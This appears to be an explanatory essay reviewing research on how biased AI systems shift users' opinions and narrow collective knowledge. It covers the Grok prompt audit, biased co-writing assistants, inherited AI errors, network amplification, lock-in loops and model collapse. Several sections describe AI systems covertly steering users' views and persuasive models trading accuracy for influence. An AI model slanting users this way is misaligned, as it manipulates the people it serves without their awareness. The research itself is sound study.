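Companies can also bias a model through the instructions they give it. On X, the "Explain this post" button has the chatbot Grok add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues took 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and ran each one five times through the prompt X had published for this feature. Grok wrote three one-sentence claims per run, for a total of 1,170. Another model then sorted the claims by stance.

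In answers to pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. In answers to pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers to the same posts, the researchers estimated that support was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts (95% interval 9 to 38).

X's prompt contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. The guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unashamedly holding an unfashionable view) accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the lean was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the other guidelines had this effect. The posts dated from 2016 and concerned one issue, so the audit is weak evidence about Grok's politics in general. It is better evidence that a company can add or remove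 a lean by changing one sentence that most people who press the button will never read.

### A lean towards existing policies

Some biases have no fixed political direction. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one of their test questions, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

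The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers. On average, they recommended going ahead about 70% of the time if the policy existed and about 34% if it was new. The researchers report that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between the dilemmas. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation.

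People also tend to prefer what already exists, often with good reason, because change has downsides. Models may have a stronger preference for it than people do. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. But the Waterloo study found no clear sign of this preference in advice about recipes and home heating.

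If chatbots treat rent caps the same way, tenants might read that introducing a cap is unwise in a city without one and that repealing it is unwise in a city that has one. A survey of the two cities together could find no average shift in opinion, even though the advice had made change harder in both.

### Writing with a model that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiment on whether a biased AI changes its users' views, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favor the view that social media is good when helping one group, and the opposite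 view when helping the other.

People who wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue that side in any given sentence as people who wrote alone, according to 500 independent judges. Their opinions in a survey afterwards shifted less. Among those whose assistant had praised social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), which researchers usually call a small effect.

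Participants were paid, so some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. This increased the effect on their writing, but people who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 30% of those whose views it contradicted said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those it agreed with. The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, since stating one might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and these recollections also differed between groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have come to remember the assistant's view as one they already held.

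Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it. A follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), used more contested questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias. The researchers had expected a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards to protect people, since both can protect against misinformation. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither reduced the shift.

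### How a suggested topic becomes one's own

Agenda-setting may explain part of this. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar assistant. The researchers played back a recording of each session so that participants could explain what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

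The interviews suggest that people often began considering a suggestion before they had finished thinking for themselves. They asked whether they agreed with it, which is easier than working out what they believe. If they agreed, they added examples from their own lives and reworded it to sound like them. One participant said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the assistant. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence, because some people changed their plans to argue against it. Participants felt in control throughout, and they could delete anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

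The logs show the same pattern. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by about 4, which would take a topic from 20% of essays to about half. When the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves, the odds were still multiplied by 1.65, which would take the same topic from 20% to 29%.

Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it responded to what people had already written, so someone who began with addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids much of this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

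This comes closer to testing agenda-setting than counting the topics in chatbot answers does, because it includes what people went on to write. But it covers only a few minutes of writing. A person who mentions loneliness in an essay because a program suggested it may not think of loneliness the next time someone brings up social media.

### Learning a machine's mistakes

It's hard to say whether the people who changed their opinions about social media were worse off, because those opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used tasks with right answers, in experiments involving 1,401 people in total.

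In one experiment, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The program amplified the error because the human answers were inconsistent, and a program trained on unreliable answers can improve its score by guessing the more common one more often. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on randomly assigned answers, 53% of which were "more sad," and it answered "more sad" every time.

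Fifty new people then did the task with the program. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with it and 61.4% of the time by the last round with it. They gave their own answer to each set before seeing the program's, so copying can't explain the increase. People who saw answers from other humans instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. People also learned less of the bias when the researchers told them that the program was a person.

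People absorbed much more of the error in some tasks than in others. In the task with faces, they took on about three-quarters of the program's bias by the end. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and an algorithm overestimated it by 25 points on average. Their own estimates rose by only about 2 points, or about 5 in a follow-up where they worked with the algorithm for longer. The two tasks measured bias differently, so the comparison is rough, but it's a reason not to assume that people take on a fixed share of a model's bias.

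The same process can make people more accurate. When an algorithm always gave the right answer about the dots, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People knew that the accurate algorithm had influenced them, but they underestimated the influence of the biased algorithm, which was just as large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, looked at a series of pictures, and chose again. Among those who saw the Stable Diffusion images, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. It hardly changed among the rest, who saw abstract patterns.

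### After the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, looked at what happens when people stop using a biased system. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from tissue images. If an image had more dark cells than light ones, the patient had the disease (the rule was reversed for half the participants). An AI labelled every image correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong.

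In an experiment with 199 people, those working with the AI misjudged 35% of these images, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI's labels were removed, the group that had used the AI still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. The difference between the groups fell from 29 points to 13, so about 45% of it remained. People who had used the AI also carried its error over to a new kind of image, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled.

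In a further experiment with 197 people, participants recovered even less. Their error rate fell from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. People who hadn't yet used the AI had an error rate of 7%, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase remained. Learning the task alone first didn't protect people, whose error rate still reached 37% once they used the AI. About 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

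Vicente and Matute say these results show influence "in the long term," but participants went straight from one phase to the next. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because people took time to start paying attention again, and those errors might have disappeared after a night's sleep. Other errors may have come from people learning a wrong rule, which could last much longer. The experiments can't separate these two causes.

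Warnings helped in this task, unlike in the co-writing experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three later experiments in which telling people about possible AI mistakes reduced how much bias they acquired. Stating how often the AI was wrong worked better than stating how often it was right. But in the experiment that included a group without AI help, people who were warned still made more errors than that group. Warnings may work better here because a suspicious person can count the cells, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has no comparable way to check whether a suggested argument has shifted their opinion.

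### What remains a month later

The largest study to measure opinions again after a real delay is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

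A month after one of the experiments, the researchers resurveyed participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. If a conversation had moved average support for a policy by ten points, about four of those points would have remained.

A single follow-up can't show how long the remaining 40% will last. If the effect keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, 16% would be left after two months and about 6% after three. But if people quickly forget some of what they heard and keep the rest, most of the 40% could last for years.

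Other studies have found both more and less persistent effects. The conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories still had an effect two months later, while the Socratic chatbot that moderated people's politics had lost some of its effect after one month. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarizes Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on climate sceptics that tended to shrink over time.

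All of these conversations were about the opinion in question, and people could remember the arguments. Editing a post or suggesting a topic is a different kind of influence. The experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, Glickman and Sharot, and Vicente and Matute ended within one session, so they don't show whether the effects last longer. A shift that people don't notice might last because they see no reason to correct it, or fade quickly because they remember no argument for it.

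Whether an AI system's influence lasts may depend more on whether people act on an opinion than on whether they remember where it came from. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) counts a belief as fully taken over from an AI system only if the person acts on it and it goes on guiding them in other situations. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the expensive shop it recommends, and keeps going there out of habit, though they may soon forget the chatbot's answer. Similarly, the tenant published her softened post under her own name, so if a neighbour challenges it, she may end up defending a position that began as an edit. This account is plausible, but the paper offers it as a theory and reports no measurements.

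### How far the experiments apply

Most of these studies use a deliberately exaggerated bias. In the Jakesch experiment, the assistant's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side 86% of the time. A commercial assistant will usually be much closer to balanced, so its effect on any one person is probably smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, though nobody knows how much smaller. Classifying invented tissue is also very different from medical practice. In at least one case from real work, reported by Kwong and colleagues and cited by Vicente and Matute, clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently without intending to. This shows that the effect can occur outside a laboratory, but not how common it is.

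Single-session studies could overstate or understate the long-term effect. Over months, people might learn to recognize an assistant's habits and discount them, but in the short term the opposite seems to happen. One of Bhat's participants read the suggestions fully for the first four sentences, then began accepting them without reading to the end. In the experiments with faces and tissue images, people's errors increased as they spent more time with the AI. However, three participants in the Bhat interviews found the assistant intrusive from the start, and people like them would probably turn it off at home.

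Firm opinions seem to offer some protection against AI influence. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics, either by debating it with a chatbot or by reading a fixed statement. The participants' opinions barely changed. With fewer than 90 people per group on average, the study could easily have missed a shift as small as the one Jakesch and colleagues found, although measuring each person's opinion before and after made small shifts easier to detect. The follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues is evidence against such protection, since it found shifts on contested topics.

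The chatbot's position also moved substantially towards the user's. When it had personal information about the user, both the user and the chatbot shifted more. Jakesch and colleagues saw the same tendency while building their assistant. If someone argued strongly against its assigned side, the assistant began to agree with them, and the researchers had to add a second hidden instruction, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have, to stop this.

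So the experiments on biased assistants may describe the less common case. A model that follows its users won't pull them all in one direction, at least when they state a clear opinion. It may instead give each of them a fluent version of what they already thought. The tenant, by contrast, asked for a better post without saying that the demand had to stay. Requests like hers leave much more room for a model's own bias to affect the result.

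## Do small influences accumulate or wash out?

A chatbot's edit made the tenant's post about rent caps more tentative. If the chatbot edits a hundred of her posts, the edits might add up to a large change, or their effects might mostly cancel out or fade. The outcome depends largely on whether the edits shift her posts in the same direction and how long each effect lasts.

### Direction

Suppose each edit moves a person's opinion by one point. A hundred edits in the same direction move it by 100 points. If each edit is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel, and the opinion typically ends up about ten points from where it began, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of edits. It therefore takes about 10,000 random edits to typically move the opinion as far as 100 edits in the same direction.

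Small influences can accumulate if they lean even slightly to one side. Suppose each edit moves the total one point toward one side or the other, and 55% favour the same side. Over 100 edits, the lean adds ten points, which is hard to tell from chance. Over 10,000 edits, it adds 1,000 points, while chance contributes about 100. A bias too weak to detect in one person's use can therefore account for nearly all of the total effect across many people.

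The same arithmetic applies across people. If a million people each receive one edit that moves their opinion by a point in a random direction, their average opinion moves by about a thousandth of a point, but if one model edits all their posts with the same lean, the average moves by a full point. Using several companies' models might not help much, because the models in the editing experiment leaned in largely similar directions. If a chatbot flatters every user, its nudges may cancel in the average while the two sides move further apart.

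### Persistence

Suppose AI-mediated information moves an opinion by half a point every month, always in the same direction. If half of the accumulated shift persists from each month to the next, the total goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and levels off at 1 point. If 95% persists, it levels off at 10 points, reaching 9 in just under four years. The limit is the size of the monthly influence divided by the share of the accumulated shift that fades each month.

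In the best measurement so far, about 40% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total effect of monthly half-point nudges levels off at about 0.8 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, each nudge leaves 0.2 points behind, and ten years of nudges add up to 24 points.

These sums assume every nudge is equally strong. Someone who has heard an argument five times may not be swayed at all by hearing it a sixth, and the voters who saw about three political ads a day for eight months barely changed their behaviour. But people talk to one another, so a nudge can also reach people who never used the AI.

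### Passing opinions through a network

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* includes a mathematical model of this process. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted it from a 1990 model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Experiments with human groups support the 1990 model.

Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, people write messages that express their current opinions, and an AI edits the messages before anyone else reads them. The AI has a neutral point, ν, which is the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and it pulls every other opinion towards that point. If the writer's opinion is x, readers see:

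y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The strength of the pull is 1 − m, so an AI with m = 0.9 moves each message a tenth of the way to ν. Each person then averages the edited messages of their neighbours in the network, giving some neighbours more weight than others, and forms a new opinion:

new opinion = λ·(innate opinion) + (1 − λ)·(average of neighbours' edited messages)

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep giving to the opinion they started with.

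Suppose the average innate opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. The first round of editing moves the average message from 0.4 to 0.44. This change of 0.04 is the one-off bias, the effect the AI would have if nobody influenced anyone else. With λ = 0.3, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.44, or 0.428. People then write from this new position, the AI moves their average message to about 0.465, and the average opinion rises to about 0.446. It eventually settles near 0.476, a shift of about 0.076, which is nearly twice the one-off bias.

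The final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The factor is about 1.9 when λ = 0.3. It is about 0.6 when λ = 0.6, so the final shift is only 0.025 and the network weakens the bias. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.9, this requires people to give their original opinions less than about 47% of the weight.

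The persistence rule applies here too. With λ = 0.3, each round adds 0.028 to the average, and 63% of the accumulated shift carries over to the next round. The process can therefore multiply a small bias, but the total shift can't exceed 0.028/0.37, or 0.076, and the average can never move past the AI's neutral point.

Tsirtsis and colleagues proved the formula under four conditions: everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits everyone's messages, its pull has the simple linear form above, and everyone has the same total influence on others. The last condition is clearly untrue of a network where one account has ten million followers and another has a dozen.

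The researchers relaxed these conditions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They used the shifts they had measured in Gemma 3's edits, had the AI edit only some users' posts, and let stubbornness vary from person to person. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when innate opinions were almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

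The figure of 8.9 applies to a very impressionable population. In the linear formula, an AI could produce a factor that large only if λ were about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people took at least about nine-tenths of each new opinion from their feeds. Even after amplification, a tiny bias can still be small. The simulation also assumes that adopters have every post edited, and that their readers take the edited opinion at face value and have no other source of news. Real adoption is less constant. For example, LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving posts in 2026 after a little over two years. Nobody has measured this kind of amplification on a real platform.

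### When the chatbot also learns from its users

The AI in that model has a fixed lean. Real chatbots also learn from people, so their answers can repeat users' own opinions back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this feedback could produce lock-in, a state that is very hard to leave even if people want to.

In a hypothetical city, 100 tenants are trying to estimate how many flats stand empty. Each gathers evidence and consults a chatbot, whose answer combines what all of them have told it. One tenant treats the answer as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats her own earlier estimate. She becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so, and its next answer is stated with more confidence too, because the same evidence has been counted several times.

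Let a be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With N − 1 people and one chatbot, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by:

(N − 1)·a·b

If this is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs old beliefs and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, old beliefs gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and early mistakes become permanent. Qiu and colleagues proved that the chance of reaching the exact truth is then zero. For 100 people, the loop passes this threshold even at a low level of trust, when a and b are both just above 0.1.

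Even a chatbot with 100 million users might not pass the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the chatbot did the same, and gave all its users together only the weight of a single person, the product would equal b, and lock-in wouldn't happen as long as people trusted the chatbot less than themselves. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. A hundred tenants who made independent mistakes could settle on a figure quite close to the truth, because their mistakes would mostly cancel. If they had all read the same wrong summary, their mistakes would be in the same direction, and they could lock in a figure far from the truth.

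Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a combined view. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. In one run, opinions started in two opposing camps and ended close to 0.9.

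This shows that the loop can work with sentences as well as numbers, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that contradicted it. All 100 agents were also copies of one model, so they may have agreed more readily than 100 different people would.

### Knowledge that people stop looking for

People can also lose knowledge without adopting any false beliefs, if they stop looking for it. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates a community in which AI makes common knowledge easier to obtain than rare knowledge. A bell curve represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

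In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something and how. Anyone who does full research draws a point at random from the whole curve. Anyone who asks the AI pays less but draws only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The latest 100 points form the public's picture of the curve. People earn more the closer their point brings this picture to the true curve, so points far from the average earn more when the public picture lacks them. People learn from earlier rounds which method earns more.

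Peterson measured the gap between public beliefs and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 if the AI was no cheaper than full research, 0.22 if it was 20% cheaper (2.3 times as large, before rounding), and 0.40 if it was half the price.

These results depend heavily on the settings. When people quickly noticed that rare knowledge was valuable, their extra research offset much of the AI's price advantage. The amount the AI leaves out also matters. The default AI cuts off more than two-fifths of the curve. That seems severe for current chatbots, since the best model in the comparison with web search scored about 16% lower than search on diversity, though the two measures are only loosely comparable. When the AI left out only what lay more than two standard deviations from the average, the effect was minimal.

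Calling this a "collapse" also requires assuming that each new generation takes the knowledge it inherits for all there is to know and searches only within it. Without generational change, the public at worst loses the tails that the AI leaves out, and the narrowing then stops. New generations do sometimes limit their search this way. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BCE that the earth goes around the sun, and Peterson suggests that scholars might have reconsidered the idea sooner if they hadn't neglected his works. But neglected ideas can be recovered, as this one was when Copernicus took it up about 1,800 years later.

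Economists have studied a related problem. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, AI advice replaces some of this work, so people contribute less. MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), describes a tipping point in a community's general knowledge, below which that knowledge and the incentive to learn can decline together. This threshold follows from stated assumptions, unlike the thresholds in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which she left undefined. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make as AI improves, which the original paper doesn't measure. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

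*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) proves a less alarming result for a mathematical model in which people either find out a fact themselves, at a cost, or ask an AI at almost no cost. Those who ask repeat the AI's answer in their own writing, and the next AI learns from that writing. As more people ask, the AI becomes less accurate, until asking is no better on balance than finding out. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding out costs 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%.

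The decline stops by itself, but by then people are on average no better off than they were before the AI existed. They do end up better off if checking an answer takes little effort. When that effort is set at 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to about 0.93, because people catch mistakes and write down the corrected facts. The finding that people gain nothing also requires that research take everyone the same effort. If the effort differs, people who would find research hardest still gain from asking the AI. Le derived these results mathematically and confirmed them in simulations, but did not test them on real users.

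### Training on AI-generated text

Similar losses can occur inside the models through model collapse, in which successive models deteriorate as each one trains on text that earlier ones produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare material disappears, from a late stage, in which the output barely resembles the original data.

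Rare material disappears because copying involves chance. Suppose a new model learns from 1,000 documents written by an old model, and each document has a one-in-1,000 chance of discussing community land trusts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions land trusts. Then no later model in the line can learn about them unless the information comes from elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple version of this process, repeated copying eventually leaves only one outcome.

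Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next generation on the replacement, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

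Developers don't usually throw away their old data, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new text to the existing data. Replacement made small language models steadily worse, while accumulation didn't. They also proved this difference for a simple linear model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the new text is a shrinking share of the data, and the error added by each generation falls roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total therefore never exceeds about 1.65 times the error added by the first generation.

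Rare features can disappear even when average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on a growing collection of face pictures, the later models still produced faces of both men and women but no longer seemed to produce any with glasses or other accessories.

Researchers also use the word "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. They argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, since companies keep human text and add to it. They estimate that if the simplest model of total collapse is right, developers could train trillions of AI models before noticing it had begun. But they expect some rare material to disappear, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

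Le's experiments give an idea of the speed, though only for very simple models trained on one book at a time. Starting with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Le measured how many of the rarer words were still in the training text after 12 generations:

| Human text added in each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |
| None, but all earlier text kept | 100% |

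The losses levelled off with all three mixtures, so a modest supply of human text stops the decline, though some loss remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the tolerable share of AI text depends on the task.

Developers filter out training text that seems to be of low quality, which can make matters worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues consider better filtering a reason for optimism, but when Le kept only the AI text that a reference model rated most likely, 2% of the rare words remained, compared with 20% without a filter. A filter that selects for familiar-looking text removes unusual text along with the errors. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little online text, predicts that the resulting harm will fall especially on those communities. It also argues that models are more likely to become narrow than to produce gibberish.

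Copied information can also go out of date. Le invented 2,000 people, gave each a home city, and moved some of them between generations of models. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the training text was fresh, models that began each generation from their predecessor's parameters gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that restarted from the original parameters. Similarly, if many webpages still repeat an earlier chatbot's description of a rent cap, a later chatbot could describe the cap as current law after the city has repealed it.

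Keeping AI text out of the training data wouldn't break every feedback loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of how models use retrieved documents, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, although the list came from a model. The study notes that something similar happened when writers relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

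### Whether several models are safer than one

Most of these experiments follow a single line of models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models would deteriorate more slowly. They divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on a different part. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training.

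After every round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model did best at first, because it had learned from all the original text, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best. When the experiment used a larger version of the model, the group of 16 did best. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original text in each round reduced the differences between groups but didn't remove the advantage of diversity.

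Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn something it lacks from a different model's text, while its own output mostly repeats what it already contains. Part of the benefit may come simply from each model in a large group training on less text per round, which helps once that text has become bad. The researchers checked several simpler explanations like this one and concluded that none fully accounted for the result.

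The models had at most 355 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. The test measured prediction, which is only indirectly related to the range of viewpoints. The researchers also made their models different on purpose. Commercial models give fairly similar answers to open-ended questions, so ten companies may provide much less diversity than the experiment's ten separately trained models did.

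Having many models also doesn't help if they all learn from a bad source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that train on one another's output. It proves, for a wide range of cases, that a model collapses if information reaches it from an unstable source, even if that information passes through other models first. A model can train only on AI text and still avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text learned from stable data.

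### Looking for the loop among real users

Of these researchers, only Qiu and colleagues have looked for such a loop in records of real use. They examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year through a public website. They extracted the concepts related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how varied those concepts were.

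Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since newer versions have learned from more recent human data. The trend turned downward at all three switches they could study.

A sudden change on a known date is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences change slowly. But a new version might also attract different users or tasks, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches. All six variants of this analysis pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

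Even a definite drop would be hard to interpret. Someone who asks a chatbot fewer moral questions may be discussing the others with friends, or may just find the chatbot more useful for spreadsheets. The data also don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate or harder to change.

Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. Outside researchers could run smaller ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either group could give some participants slightly slanted answers for a year, then survey all participants several times afterwards to learn whether the shifts had levelled off and whether they faded completely.

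## Is a loss of diversity harmful, and can it be undone?

If AI systems make people's ideas more alike, that isn't necessarily bad. Doctors once disagreed about whether smoking causes lung cancer, and now almost all agree that it does, which is an improvement. The harm depends on which ideas disappear, when they disappear, and whether people could get them back.

### Settling too early

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that people who suppress it assume they can't be wrong. It may be mostly false but contain some truth the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view, and may end up repeating words they barely understand. Mill was writing about censorship and social pressure. A chatbot that never mentions eviction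 doesn't stop anyone from discussing it, but people can forget the reasons for their views whether opposing opinions are suppressed or just never come up.

Medicine has an example of a true opinion that nearly disappeared. In the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed bacteria for peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or upper intestine, and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 an American specialist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation, and the authorities fined a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, for treating ulcers with antibiotics. Robin Warren saw the bacteria under a microscope in 1979. He and Barry Marshall had trouble convincing their colleagues, so Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria,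 fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to argue that a research community can settle too early on the worse of two theories even if all its members reason sensibly. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients but don't know that a new one cures 60%. If one of them tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a one in six chance that it will cure four or fewer. If every doctor hears of this result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If five groups each run a trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five get such a poor result is about one in 8,000.

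In Zollman's simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods with nearly equal success rates. They use whichever looks better so far, based on their own results and those of their contacts. Groups that shared all their results found the better method less often than groups in which each scientist heard from only two others. But very stubborn scientists did best when they shared everything, because they didn't abandon a method after a few bad results. Scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

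*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that limited communication is an advantage only under some settings of the model, though the benefit of transient diversity is much more consistent across models. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mix of research approaches helped a simulated community only if the problem was hard enough. A city may need several opinions about how a rent cap would affect construction, but it doesn't need them about when the library closes.

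### Many deciders, one algorithm

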